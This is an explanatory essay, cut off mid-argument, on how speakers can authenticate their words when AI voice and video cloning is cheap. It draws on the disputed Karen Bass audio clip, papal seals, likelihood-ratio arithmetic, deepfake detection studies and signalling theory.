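# How trusted speakers can prove their words are theirs when imitation is cheap

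## What does it take to authenticate a speaker?

Source authentication means establishing that a statement comes from the person or institution whose name it carries. People do this routinely, as when they recognise a friend's voice on the phone or a colleague's turn of phrase in an email. It has become harder because software can now cheaply copy a voice, a face or a writing style. Megan Cerullo's October 2026 CBS News article, *AI deepfakes pose risks to consumers, voters and others, security experts warn*, describes deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people) as very easy to produce. It cites an estimate by the security vendor Doppel that fewer than 10% of people can recognise an audio deepfake. If that is even roughly right, sounding like a trusted speaker is poor proof of being that speaker. Listeners need other evidence, and whoever supplies it gains influence over whom the public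 believes.

On 3 December 2026, a 23-second audio clip surfaced on VeniceIntel, an X account that covers local crime and fraud. In it, a voice like that of Los Angeles mayor Karen Bass said the city could stand to lose a few gardeners and cooks, since the next people to cross the border illegally would replace them. The founder of a group called the Santa Monica Coalition shared the clip and said that multiple AI sources had verified it, as the local site MyNewsLA reported in *Bass Blasts 'AI-Generated' Audio Clip of Her Circulating Online* (2026). By the next morning, the conservative site RedState had published an article about her lack of a reply, *Karen Bass Silent As Alleged Audio on Replacing Gardeners* (Weiss, 2026). Later that day, Bass said, "The audio clip circulating online is fake. It is AI-generated," in a statement that appears in Newsroom America's *Mayor Bass Says Circulating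 Audio Clip Impersonating Her Voice Is AI-Generated Fake* (2026). Her staff also posted a warning on social media that did not identify the clip or where it came from.

That coverage mentions no outside analysis of the recording, so the public had her word against that of a man with some unnamed AI tools. She may well have been telling the truth. Voice clones were already in use in that year's mayoral race. Seedorff (2026) reported in *Fake AI voice posing as Nithya Raman draws ethics complaints* that the campaign of her rival, Nithya Raman, had filed complaints against a super PAC (a political spending group independent of the candidates) over an AI voice impersonating Raman. But a politician caught on a real recording would have every reason to issue the same two sentences. Bass had also already lost the election, according to Kim (2026) in *LA Mayor Attributes Reelection Defeat to Palisades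 Fire and AI Campaign*, which weakened one obvious motive for faking her voice and one for lying about the recording.

A tamper-proof copy of her denial would have proved that the denial was hers, which nobody doubted. The dispute was over whether the clip was hers, and it is hard to prove that you never said something. If the clip came from a real occasion, she could have released the full recording, but otherwise she had nothing to release. The voice in the clip starts in mid-thought, with a mention of University of California campuses, as though somebody had cut the passage from a longer talk.

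Evidence is easier to find when the recording is real. In September 2026 fact-checkers examined a video, suspected of being AI-generated, in which the actor Mel Gibson criticised Bass and the state's governor, Gavin Newsom. Lead Stories' *Mel Gibson Video Criticizing Gavin Newsom And Karen Bass Is NOT Fake* (2026) traced it to a podcast from summer 2025, cited press coverage of the remarks, and reported that six detection tools had classed the footage as not AI-generated. Public events tend to leave a trail like this. Fabricated events do not, but neither do most genuine private remarks, so a listener can infer little from the missing trail behind the Bass clip.

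### Three parties and four questions

Authenticating a speaker involves three parties. The principal is the person or institution in whose name a statement circulates. An impostor is anyone who presents a statement as the principal's when it is not, even if they believe it is. The listener has to decide what to believe, usually without access to either of them. An impostor can deceive the listener by passing off a fake as real, and a principal can do so by disowning something real. A method of authentication is useful to the extent that it gives the principal something that an impostor cannot produce and the listener can check.

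People who call a statement "authentic" tend to conflate four questions: who said it, whether anyone has altered it, whether it is true, and whether the speaker deserves trust. Los Angeles politics offers examples of nearly every way the answers can differ.

The Bass clip raised almost entirely the question of who said it, but the dispute over an older recording of the mayor was about what she had discussed. In 2025 somebody leaked part of a phone call she had made three days before the Palisades fire, and it drew millions of views. FOX 11's *Recorded call with LA Mayor Karen Bass resurfaces as dispute grows* reports that her campaign accepted that the conversation took place. The business owner who recorded it said he had warned her about the winds and the risk of fire, while the campaign said the two had discussed law enforcement operations in MacArthur Park. He had recorded only about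 90 seconds. The excerpt could have perfect integrity, meaning that nobody has altered it since she spoke, and still not settle the argument, because integrity covers only what a recording contains, not what it leaves out.

Authenticating a message does not show that it is true. In August 2026 Bass promoted a poll that gave her a double-digit lead over Raman. An outfit called Median Strategies had issued the poll under its own name, but had made it up. The poll would have passed a flawless check of source and integrity. Median Strategies described the stunt as a "social experiment" in how polling information spreads without verification, according to Patton (2026), in *Mayor Bass Incidentally Promotes Fake Poll Showing Double-Digit Lead Over Nithya Raman*. LAist's *A fake poll fooled the LA mayor's campaign* treats the episode as a warning to other politicians. A forged message can also be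 true, as when a prankster forges an evacuation order in a mayor's name and happens to be right about the fire.

Whether a speaker deserves trust depends on their record over many statements, including how often they are correct and whether they admit mistakes, and on what they stand to gain. It is hard to see how anyone could judge this without proof that the speaker made those statements, though such proof is not enough on its own. A listener cannot, for example, hold a bad forecast against a forecaster who can plausibly deny making it.

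### Marks, channels and seals

For most of history, people identified speakers by marks that few others could reproduce, chiefly the voice, the face and handwriting. When the speaker was far away, they relied on the channel, such as a messenger they knew or a letter that arrived by the usual route from the usual office. Forgers could defeat all of these methods, but the methods usually worked because a good copy took rare skill or long practice and the forger ran some risk of getting caught.

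A seal moved the mark from the body to an object. Its owner pressed a small engraved metal die, called a matrix, into wax, clay or lead, and a reader who knew the design could tell whose matrix had made the impression. A seal that held a letter shut also gave a rough test of tampering, since a snooper had to break it to open the letter. Engraving a convincing matrix was slow, expert work, but anyone who got hold of an existing one could use it in a moment, so the owner had to guard it.

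Popes long authenticated their letters with a signet ring, the Ring of the Fisherman. Clement IV mentioned it in a thirteenth-century letter as the seal for a pope's private correspondence. Later popes used it on briefs, which are official but less formal letters, until a red ink stamp replaced the wax in 1842. A separate seal made the lead impressions on weightier documents, which apostolic letters still carry. But someone could steal a seal and use it. In 1588 the Spanish ambassador in Rome reported that a papal cup-bearer had stolen the ring from Sixtus V. A pope's death created a similar problem, because it left a working seal with no rightful user. The camerlengo, the cardinal who administers church property between popes, therefore used to smash the ring and seal with a hammer in front of the other cardinals, so that nobody could issue documents in the dead pope's name.

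The custom has outlived the ring's practical use. After Pope Francis died, the Holy See Press Office (2025) announced that his ring and lead seal had been annulled at the cardinals' meeting of 6 May 2025. OSV News reported that a woman scratched a cross into each of them, and Catholic News Agency (2025) says the purpose was to prevent anyone from misusing them to seal official documents.

The modern word for this is revocation, the public withdrawal of a credential that people should no longer trust. The papal version already has the features that make revocation hard. It has to be public, because a secret destruction would give nobody a reason to doubt a later impression. The cardinals watched, and the Vatican released a video. It does nothing about a duplicate made beforehand. It also takes time. The seals remained intact for 15 days after Francis died on 21 April. When journalists asked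 about the wait, the Vatican's press director, Matteo Bruni, replied that church rules set no precise moment for the destruction.

### How much a piece of evidence is worth

Voices, seals and denials are all evidence, and two numbers describe how much a piece of evidence should change a listener's belief. These numbers are easiest to explain with an invented example.

Suppose anonymous accounts have posted 100 clips of a politician's voice, of which 20 are genuine and 80 are fake. The base rate of genuine clips is 20%, so before listening to any one clip, we should think it has a 20% chance of being genuine. Somebody who knows the politician well then plays all 100 and notes which ones sound right. Of the 20 genuine clips, 19 sound right, and the other was recorded over a bad phone line. Only 4 of the 80 fakes sound right, because the imitators are clumsy.

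The likelihood ratio is the number of times more often a piece of evidence appears when the speaker is genuine than when the speaker is fake. Here "it sounds like her" appears for 95% of genuine clips and 5% of fakes, a ratio of 19. In all 23 clips sound right, and 19 of those are genuine, so a clip that passes the test has an 83% chance of being real. The general rule is simplest in odds:

$$\text{odds after the evidence} = \text{odds before it} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

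The odds before were 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 19 gives 4.75 to 1, which is the same 83%.

If the imitators now use a good voice cloner, 72 of the 80 fakes sound right. The genuine clips and the listener's ear are unchanged, but the likelihood ratio drops to 95/90, or about 1.06. A ratio of exactly 1 would mean that the evidence carried no information. Only 19 of the 91 clips that pass are genuine, or 21%, compared with the 20% the listener began with.

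The base rate matters just as much. With the clumsy imitators and their ratio of 19, a clip that sounds right to the listener has a nearly 99% probability of being real if it comes from a source where 80 in every 100 clips are genuine. If only 1 in 100 is genuine, the probability is 16% for the same listener making the same judgment. This is a large part of why the channel has always mattered so much.

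The same arithmetic applies to denials. Suppose the politician disowns every fake clip and the embarrassing half of the genuine ones. A denial is then half as likely for a genuine clip as for a fake, a ratio of 0.5, so it lowers the chance that a clip is real from 50% to 33%. If she disowned only one genuine clip in 20, a denial would lower that chance from 50% to below 5%. Nobody knows these rates for Karen Bass, or for almost any public figure, which is roughly the difficulty her listeners faced.

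Several pieces of evidence can be combined by multiplying their ratios, but only if they are independent, meaning that an error in one does not make an error in another more likely. Six detection tools that learned from similar data may all miss the same fake, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among six independent tools. The ratio can also change as impostors adapt, which is why the voice test in the example went from excellent to useless even though the people using it changed nothing.

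### The candidates

An authentication method produces evidence that is common when the real speaker is talking and rare when an impostor is. Six kinds of method are in use or on offer, and an impostor has to get past each in a different way.

- Recognition: the listener compares the voice, face or prose with what they remember of the principal, or gives the comparison to software. The impostor needs a close enough copy.
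- Costly production: the principal does something expensive or difficult in the course of making the statement, such as travelling to deliver it in person. The impostor has to find the cost worth paying, or find a way round it.
- Signatures: the principal attaches a number that only the holder of a secret key can feasibly compute and that anyone can check. The impostor needs the key, or needs to convince listeners that some other key is the principal's.
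- Controlled channels: the statement appears in a place where only the principal is supposed to be able to publish, such as an official website or a known phone number. The impostor has to break in, or build a passable imitation of the place.
- Shared secrets: principal and listener agree on a password beforehand, or fall back on something that only the two of them know. The impostor has to learn it or talk the listener out of asking.
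- Reputation backed by penalties: the principal, or somebody who vouches for the principal, stands to lose custom, money or a court case if the attribution proves false. The impostor has to stay out of reach of the penalty, or not mind paying it.

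## Can people or machines still spot an imitation?

People recognise voices automatically, so recognition will keep shaping what they believe whether or not it is still reliable. Several research groups have measured how reliable it is against current imitation software.

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, asked 304 people to judge whether the same person was speaking in pairs of short clips. The researchers cloned the voices of 220 US residents with a tool from ElevenLabs, whose cloning service costs as little as $5 a month. The two clips in a pair had different words, and the listeners didn't know that some of the voices might be synthetic. When both clips were real recordings of one person, the median listener answered "same" every time. When one clip was a clone, the median listener answered "same" 83.3% of the time.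 For real recordings of two different people whom software had matched for similar voices, the figure was 11.1%.

These figures give a rough likelihood ratio for "it sounds like her". The ratio is 100 to 11.1, or about 9, against a human sound-alike, and 100 to 83.3, or 1.2, against a clone. A listener who starts at 50% should move to 90% if the only possible impostors are people with similar voices, but only to 55% if the impostor has a cloning tool. The numbers are illustrative, since a median across listeners is not quite a rate across clips, and the sound-alikes were ordinary people rather than trained mimics. Still, these details are too small to account for the difference between 9 and 1.2.

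The listeners did not know the speakers and compared one short clip with another. Someone who has heard a politician for years would presumably do better. Barrington and colleagues cite an earlier study of political speeches in which people told real videos from fabricated ones at least 80% of the time, but did worse with the sound alone. On the other hand, participants in an experiment give the voice their full attention, which few people do when a clip comes up in their feed.

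### Does it sound human?

A listener who cannot tell whose voice it is might still notice that it is not human. Barrington and colleagues tested this with another 300 people, who classified clips one at a time as real or AI-generated. They correctly classified 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025), 50 British listeners did worse than Barrington's. They called the clones human 58% of the time and the real voices human 62% of the time, a difference that could be chance. Differences between the clips may explain much of the gap between the two studies. Lavan's team used single sentences that people had read aloud, and removed breaths and background noise because they reasoned that a deceiver would clean up a fake too. Barrington's team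 kept both and included answers to open-ended questions, and their listeners did better with longer and unscripted speech. In a follow-up with 30 people, median accuracy was 56.7% on scripted clips and 76.7% on unscripted ones, but the unscripted clips also tended to be longer, and the analysis could not separate the two effects.

People are not very good at knowing which cues help them. Many of Barrington's listeners said they had relied on background noise, but the researchers found no sign that it affected performance. The weaker performers relied as much on breathing, which can mislead, as on inflection.

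Lavan's team also found that listeners were less likely to judge real voices human when they heard them among voice clones. Listeners who heard 40 human recordings mixed with clones called them human 62% of the time. A separate group of 50 listeners heard the same recordings mixed with generic AI voices, which imitated nobody and sounded more artificial, and called them human 81% of the time. The likely reason is that repeatedly hearing convincing fakes makes listeners doubt their own judgment, even of real speech.

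### Growing doubt about real speech

If that happens within one session of an experiment, it may also be happening to the public over years. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) has the best evidence so far. It uses an online game, open to anyone, in which players label clips real or fake. Half the clips are real, and players see after each answer whether they were correct. A 2021 version drew 472 players and used 13 speech-generating systems. The 2026 version collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 players, on 138 systems. Between the two, accuracy on fakes fell only slightly, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%.

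Müller and Choong conclude that people hear the flaws in fakes as well as they used to and have only become more sceptical, but I think the fakes probably became harder to detect and players made up for it by doubting more of everything. Accuracy on fakes has to be read alongside accuracy on real speech, because somebody who calls every clip fake scores 100% on fakes and 0% on real speech. With an even mix of clips, the share that players called fake rose from about 50% to 54%. If only suspicion had changed, accuracy on fakes should have gone up, but it went slightly down. A player's judgement that a clip was fake also became weaker evidence that it was. In 2021 players were 2.7 times as likely to call a fake clip fake as to call a real one fake, and by 2026 this had dropped to 2.0.

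The comparison calls for some caution. The players chose to take part in a deepfake-spotting game, and they tended to be young. Some of the real clips in 2026 came from a collection that did not exist in 2021, so part of the drop may reflect different recordings rather than different listeners. Müller is also affiliated with Resemble AI, which sells synthetic voices and whose technology is among those in the game, though it is hard to see how that would produce this result.

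The 71.2% is also an average over good and bad fakes, and an impostor can choose a good one. Players caught 75.4% of the clips from an older family of systems but only 61.3% of those from commercial services, which are among the easiest to use. Average accuracy rose slightly with practice, from 67.0% in players' first five rounds to 71.0% after more than fifteen, with no further gain beyond about twenty. Some of that gain may come from weaker players giving up, and players were told the right answer after each clip, which doesn't happen outside a game.

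### Video without sound

People often miss fakes on video too, even though an impostor has more to get right. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) presents a test collection of 271 real clips and 2,420 from seven recent video generators, each showing one person speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer. About 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, correctly identified 76.0% of the real clips but only 52.6% of the fakes. They caught more of the fakes, 74.5% and 69.8%, in two other collections, where the fakes were mostly made by swapping or animating faces in existing footage.

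The test was harder than ordinary viewing in one respect. Each clip was silent and lasted five seconds, so viewers could not notice a strange voice or lips that failed to match the words. The test also measured something slightly different from impersonation, because many of the clips were made from a written description of a real video, such as a bearded man in a red T-shirt, and show an invented person instead of imitating a real one.

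Three of the generators could also start from the first frame of a real video, which is much closer to how an impostor would use a photograph of the person they are imitating. Volunteers caught only 35% of those clips. They caught 25.2% of the clips from LTX 2.3, a free model, and mistook 24.0% of the real clips for fakes, so they judged LTX 2.3's output to be real about as often as real footage. Each clip took about three minutes to make on one high-end graphics processor.

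To make the studies comparable, the table below gives the share of real clips and the share of imitated clips that people judged genuine, along with the likelihood ratio, which is the ratio of the two.

| Study | Imitations | Real clips judged genuine | Imitations judged genuine | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | ElevenLabs voice clones | 67.4% | 39.2% | 1.7 |
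| Lavan and colleagues | ElevenLabs voice clones, tidied up | 62% | 58% | 1.1 |
| Müller and Choong | all 138 speech systems | 64.1% | 28.8% | 2.2 |
| Müller and Choong | commercial speech systems | 64.1% | 38.7% | 1.7 |
| Shykula and colleagues | all seven video generators | 76.0% | 47.4% | 1.6 |
| Shykula and colleagues | LTX 2.3, from a real first frame | 76.0% | 74.8% | 1.0 |

At a ratio of 1.7, a clip that had an even chance of being real has a 63% chance once it passes, so a listener who trusted every clip that passed would be wrong about more than a third of them. The voice clones in the first two rows date from early 2025 or before, and the ratio for today's clones would probably be closer to 1.

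### Why detectors fail on new generators

Software can do much better. Müller and Choong ran an automatic detector on every clip in their game, and it was right 94.5% of the time. If it errs equally often on real and fake clips, it is about 17 times more likely to flag a fake clip than a real one (a likelihood ratio of about 17).

The nine leading video detectors that Shykula and colleagues tested did far worse. Each detector's score is the chance that it rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip, so guessing at random would score 50%. The detectors scored between 75.6% and 94.3% on an existing collection of celebrity deepfakes, but between 44.0% and 69.7% on DF26.

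The reason is how developers train these detectors. A developer gives the detector many real and fake examples, and training tunes it to whatever differences separate them. All nine detectors had learned from FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of real videos with altered faces. That kind of forgery leaves traces mostly in the face and its movements. A modern generator makes the whole scene from scratch, so there is no altered patch to find, and the training gave the detector no reason to pick up any traces the generator does leave.

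A retraining experiment supports this explanation. Shykula and colleagues retrained the best of the nine detectors on clips from a single generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5. Its score on Google's Veo 3.1, which was absent from its training data, rose from 76.6% to 95.6%. On Kling 3.0, also absent, its score fell from 71.0% to 69.9%. Retraining it on LTX 2.3 instead lowered its average score across all the generators. Training on one generator can therefore improve detection of another, but nobody seems able to predict which.

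Müller's detector reached 94.5% accuracy, but it may have been trained on speech from many of the systems in the test. Its training data was a mix of public and private material, and most of the fakes in the game came from published collections, one of which Müller and Choong had helped to build. They do not report how many of the 138 systems were new to the detector. If most were familiar, the 94.5% does not show how well it would detect a voice cloner released last week. Even in this test, accuracy fell to 83.7% on systems that produce speech piece by piece, much as a language model produces text, and these systems dominate open-source speech generation. Müller and Choong themselves warn that detectors generalise poorly to systems they have not seen.

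Fact-checkers sometimes run a clip through several detectors, but tools trained on the same data can make the same mistakes. On both Veo 3.1 and xAI's Grok Imagine, eight of the nine video detectors did worse than chance, meaning that they tended to rate the fakes as less likely to be fake than the real clips. The man who shared the Bass clip said that multiple AI sources had verified it, but that was very weak evidence without the names of the tools and some indication of their accuracy on recent voice cloners.

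Human viewers and software make different mistakes, so a newsroom gains something from using both. The volunteers caught 76.5% of the Grok clips that fooled most detectors, while several detectors scored around 80% on the LTX clips that volunteers could not tell from real footage.

Detection has two further problems that better training data would not fix. An impostor can run drafts through a public detector and post only one that passes. Also, if 1 clip in 100 is fake and a detector is 17 times as likely to flag a fake clip as a real one, about 85% of the clips it flags will be real. Companies that sell voice generators could make detection easier by adding inaudible watermarks, but as Barrington and colleagues point out, scammers would move to services that leave them out.

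### Letting speakers search for their own imitations

Speakers have an advantage over any listener or detector because they know what they have and have not said. YouTube has built a tool that uses this knowledge. *Likeness detection* (Rijo, 2026) explains that a channel owner or manager enrols with a government ID and a short selfie video, from which YouTube computes a mathematical template of the face. The system scans each new upload once and queues possible matches for the enrolled person, who can request a video's removal or leave it up. The software can tolerate mistakes because someone who knows which videos are genuine reviews its matches. YouTube's help page warns that the queue may include genuine footage and that the scan can miss fakes.

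YouTube opened its likeness detection tool to creators in its partner programme in October 2025, to a pilot group of officials, candidates and journalists in March 2026, and to adult creators generally in May. At first the tool matched only faces. In September YouTube announced that it was adding voice to improve the matches, according to Macdonald (2026) in *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*, although Stout, in *Made on YouTube 2026*, describes voice as coming later. On 4 December the company began to roll out a separate tool that looks for AI copies of participating artists' singing voices, as Diab (2026) announced in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*.

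Finding a fake does not guarantee its removal. YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* says so, and the company makes allowances for parody and satire. Since August 2026, an enrolled person has also been able to file a claim that blocks a video entirely. The uploader can dispute the claim on four grounds, including that nobody altered the content or made it with AI. Somebody then has to weigh the subject's word against the uploader's to decide whether the footage is real, as in the Bass dispute. A politician has a motive to file such a claim against a real but embarrassing video, and YouTube's policy of leaving genuine footage up protects the video only if YouTube can tell that it is genuine.

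Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026) reports that creators flagged relatively few videos for removal, and that a YouTube executive described most matches as fairly benign. That was before politicians had the tool, and they may attract nastier imitations than creators do.

The tool covers only YouTube videos uploaded after the speaker enrols. It would not have caught the Bass clip, which was audio and appeared on X. It also doesn't help viewers judge a video that stays up, because the whole exchange is between the speaker, the uploader and YouTube.

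### Do recordings keep people honest?

In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, the philosopher Rini (2020) thought the main danger was that people would learn to distrust all recordings, rather than that they would believe fakes. The fall in accuracy on real speech since 2021 is at least a hint that this is happening.

Rini starts from the fact that most of what anyone knows comes from other people's word. Relying on it is reasonable partly because speakers who lie or talk carelessly risk their reputations. Recordings raise that risk, sometimes by exposing a particular falsehood. In 2018 a Japanese finance official, Junichi Fukuda, denied sexually harassing a reporter. She had recorded him on her phone, and he soon had to resign, although he continued to deny it and said he could not tell whether the voice was his. Much more often, in Rini's view, no one needs to play a recording, because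 people who know they might be recorded are more careful about what they say.

Rini argues that a recording can check what people say only because it is a different kind of evidence from somebody's word. A photograph of a temple lets the viewer see the temple, whereas a painting is only as reliable as the painter. Once everybody knows that software can fabricate recordings, a disputed recording is only as reliable as the person who vouches for it, so it becomes another piece of testimony and can't serve as an outside check. Rini expects this to happen through a series of public disputes over recordings. These would matter even if the public guessed right each time, because a speaker caught on tape could always claim the tape was fake, and the incentive to be honest would slowly weaken.

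One objection is that people kept trusting photographs after Photoshop. Rini answers, in part, that a doubter could once ask for a second recording of the same event, which was strong evidence because it was so hard to fake on request. A generator can now produce as many recordings as anyone asks for, so ones that look independent may all have come from one person with one tool.

Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, replies that believing a recording has always depended on trusting other people. People who believe a thermometer rely on whoever designed, calibrated and maintained it, even if they never think about them. Similarly, a viewer who believes a news photograph relies on photographers and editors who treat manipulation as misconduct and punish it. If that is right, fakes make recordings somewhat less reliable, as misleading edits and false captions already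 do, but don't make recordings a new kind of evidence.

The best part of Habgood-Coote's case is its history. In 1869, after the trial of a man who sold double exposures as photographs of ghosts, a New York newspaper asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" In 1871 the Paris photographer Eugène Appert pasted heads onto posed actors to depict atrocities by the Paris Commune, and sold the results as genuine. Film-makers later used toy boats to fake naval battles from the Spanish-American War, and American newspapers routinely doctored pictures for decades. Habgood-Coote follows the historian Andie Tucher, who argues that this changed because press photographers came to see themselves as professionals who recorded facts, and "faker" became an insult. Detection devices played little part. He thinks the current enthusiasm for such devices distracts from the harder work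 of repairing the institutions that handle recordings.

His premise that convincing deepfakes are hard to make is out of date. He said they required large sets of images and considerable skill, and he pointed to crude fakes of the Russian and Ukrainian presidents from 2022. But his historical argument mostly holds, because Victorian newspapers could doctor pictures easily enough and eventually chose not to.

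I find Habgood-Coote convincing about recordings that come from people with a reputation to lose. Professional norms worked on photographers because an editor could sack them. Those norms constrain anonymous accounts much less, and a large share of the exposures Rini cares about come from leaks, often by people who need to stay anonymous. Rini asks readers to imagine Richard Nixon dismissing the "smoking gun" Watergate tape as a fake. Even if today's software had existed, he would have struggled, because the tape came from his own recording system and he had handed it over. Fukuda would have had a better chance, because the public would have had to weigh his denial against the word of the reporter who made the recording. If she had leaked it anonymously, they would have had little to judge it by except how it sounded.

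## What keeps a signal honest when copying is cheap?

A familiar voice was good evidence of who was speaking while few impostors could copy it. Economists and biologists have studied the general problem since the 1970s. A sender knows something that a receiver cannot observe, such as how able a worker is or whether a caller is really the mayor, and can often gain by lying about it. A signal is anything the sender does or shows that the receiver uses to infer the hidden fact. Signalling theory is about when the receiver can safely rely on a signal.

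### Spence's condition

Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) gives the standard answer for employers who cannot tell how productive an applicant will be. In his example, one group of workers is worth 1 to an employer and another is worth 2. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but y units of it cost the less productive group y, counting effort as well as money, and the more productive group only y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units and 1 to everyone else.

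Reaching the education bar, y*, raises a worker's pay by 1. It costs the less productive workers y*, so they won't bother if y* is above 1. It costs the more productive workers y*/2, so they will bother if y* is below 2. Any bar between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the two groups perfectly, and the employer's belief that educated applicants are more productive turns out to be correct.

The same reasoning applies to proving who you are. If being believed is worth B, a signal separates genuine senders from impostors when

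$$C_{\text{genuine}} < B < C_{\text{impostor}}$$

where each C is what it costs that sender to give the signal. (If a genuine sender and an impostor gain different amounts from being believed, each cost has to be compared with that sender's own benefit.) Economists call the result a separating equilibrium, a stable state in which genuine senders give the signal and impostors do not find it worth giving.

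Voice cloning breaks the requirement that faking a signal must cost more than the faker would gain. Suppose a fraudster would gain $1,000 by passing as a company's chief executive on the phone. Finding and rehearsing a gifted mimic could easily have cost more than that, whereas a cloning service costs a few dollars a month. Speaking is still as easy as ever for the chief executive, but that no longer sets them apart from the fraudster, who can now imitate their voice for far less than $1,000.

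An employer in Spence's example could respond to cheaper education by requiring more of it. If a new teaching method halved everyone's costs, requiring a level between 2 and 4 would separate the groups as well as before. But if only the less productive group's cost fell, from y to y/2, no requirement would separate them, because both groups would face the same costs and make the same choice. Voices are roughly in this second situation. A listener gains little by asking for a longer speech, since software can read out a thousand words almost as easily as ten.

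Spence uses "signal" for things people can change about themselves and "index" for things they can't, such as their age. A voice used to be an index for most practical purposes, but cloning has turned it into a signal that is nearly free to change.

Separation can also leave honest people worse off. Without signalling, Spence's employer would pay everyone the average productivity. If fewer than half of the workers are in the less productive group, that average is above 1.5. Any education requirement that separates the two groups leaves the more productive workers with less than 1.5 after paying for their education, so they would be better off without the signal. Similarly, where impostors are rare, a burdensome proof of identity could harm genuine speakers more than the impostors did.

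### Honest speakers need not pay

Spence's condition requires only that faking a signal would burden impostors more than it benefits them, so a trustworthy signal need not burden genuine senders. Many biologists held a version of the opposing view, known as the handicap principle, which the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 to explain ornaments such as the peacock's tail. On this account, a big tail is honest because it is a burden.

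Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, make the point with a toy model. Each sender has some quality q and chooses a level s to advertise. Advertising anything up to one's true quality is free, and advertising more than that is fatal:

$$D(q,s) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s \le q \\ \infty & \text{if } s > q \end{cases}$$

A sender of quality 5 would die if it advertised 6. Advertising 4 would do it no direct harm, but receivers would then treat it as a 4, which is worse for it than being treated as a 5. Its best choice is therefore to advertise 5, which also does it no harm. The same holds for senders of every other quality, so they all signal honestly without harming themselves. Receivers who take the signals at face value are always right and have no reason to stop.

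Real costs don't jump from zero to infinity, so Lachmann and colleagues also show that a smooth cost curve can keep signals honest. At the honest level, the extra cost of exaggerating slightly has to equal the extra benefit. This fixes the slope of the curve at that point but barely restricts its height. The curve can stay close to zero for every honest signal and then bend sharply upwards just past the truth.

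Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, proved a more general version. Write z for how much the sender gets out of the receiver, and ẑ for how much the receiver would choose to give if it knew the truth. In the simplest case, the sender's total payoff near ẑ has to take the form

$$w(z) = B(\hat z) + D - \varepsilon\,(z-\hat z)^2 + \dots$$

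Here B(ẑ) is the benefit of getting ẑ, D is whatever an honest sender gains or loses by giving the signal, and ε is a positive number that sets how quickly the payoff drops as the sender strays from the truth. The payoff peaks at ẑ whatever D is, so honesty is equally stable whether an honest sender loses a little, loses nothing, or even gains by signalling.

This means principals don't have to waste money or travel across the country to prove who they are. They need a signal that is easy for them to produce and hard for anyone else to forge, as a papal seal was.

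### What makes a false claim expensive

Something still has to make false claims difficult or risky. Lachmann and colleagues compare the peacock with the house sparrow. A peahen wants a mate with good genes, but those will only show in her offspring, long after she has chosen. She can't check a male's claim in time or punish him for misleading her, so she has to rely on a tail that a weak male can't grow. Male sparrows signal their fighting ability with a patch of black throat feathers that takes almost no resources to grow. The signal stays fairly honest, though biologists argue about how honest, because other sparrows can test the claim by picking a fight, and they attack birds whose patches exaggerate their ability.

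Cronk argues in *The application of animal signaling theory to human phenomena* that hard-to-fake signals are favoured when senders and receivers have conflicting interests as broad groups but shared interests as individuals. Proving identity fits this condition. Many people who phone claiming to be from a bank are thieves, so customers have good reason to suspect such callers in general. But the real bank and its customer both want the customer to recognise a genuine call.

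Such signals are vulnerable because senders always have a reason to look for easier ways to produce them. Lachmann and colleagues note that a series of these innovations could bring down a signalling system. Voice cloning is one such innovation. Penalties that receivers impose are safer in this respect because senders don't control them, so a better voice cloner does not reduce the prison sentence for fraud.

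Punishment can fall on honest signalers by mistake. If sparrows often misread each other's feathers, even birds that signal honestly get into harmful fights. Likewise, a speaker suffers when the public takes their real recording for a fake. Signals that depend on punishment therefore have to be easy to read accurately.

Reputation is a slower form of punishment, in which receivers stop believing or dealing with a sender who has let them down. Spence remarks that signalling costs take the place of reputation for people who enter a market too rarely to build one, such as the typical job applicant. A newspaper or a mayor makes statements every day and has a lot of credibility to lose, so listeners can believe them without any expensive display. Lachmann and colleagues point out that language makes reputation more effective, because people can tell one another who has lied.

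Reputation helps protect listeners from a principal who might lie, but it does much less against an impostor. *Trust in Signs* (2001), by the economist Michael Bacharach and the sociologist Diego Gambetta, explains why. People can't see trustworthiness directly, so they infer it from signs and must then decide whether to trust those signs. Identity is one of the most common. A listener recognises someone by a name, a face or a signature, and expects them to behave as they did before. An impostor who copies the identifying mark benefits from the principal's record without having earned it. If the fraud is discovered, the principal's reputation suffers most of the damage, so the threat of losing a reputation doesn't deter the impostor.

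Lachmann and colleagues expect people to need costly signals when an encounter is one-off, when nobody can verify the claim, or when the gain from lying exceeds the likely punishment. A scammer who clones a relative's voice and calls to ask for an urgent transfer is making a one-off call and probably expects to get away with it. Whether the claim can be verified depends on what the listener is prepared to do to check it.

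### When is it worth checking?

In *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry*, Fearon (2013) treats impersonation as something like bluffing in poker. In Spence's model, employers cannot investigate applicants, so the better workers have to set themselves apart. In Fearon's model, genuine people present themselves as usual, and the receiver decides whether a check is worth making.

Three numbers describe the receiver's problem. A check costs d, being fooled costs l, and a fake survives a check with probability p. Suppose a share x of the people making some claim are impostors. A receiver who never checks loses xl per claim on average. A receiver who always checks pays d each time and still loses xpl to the fakes that get through. Checking is the better choice when

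$$x > \frac{d}{l\,(1-p)}$$

If a check costs 1, being fooled costs 100 and a fake survives 20% of checks, the threshold is 1/80, or 1.25%.

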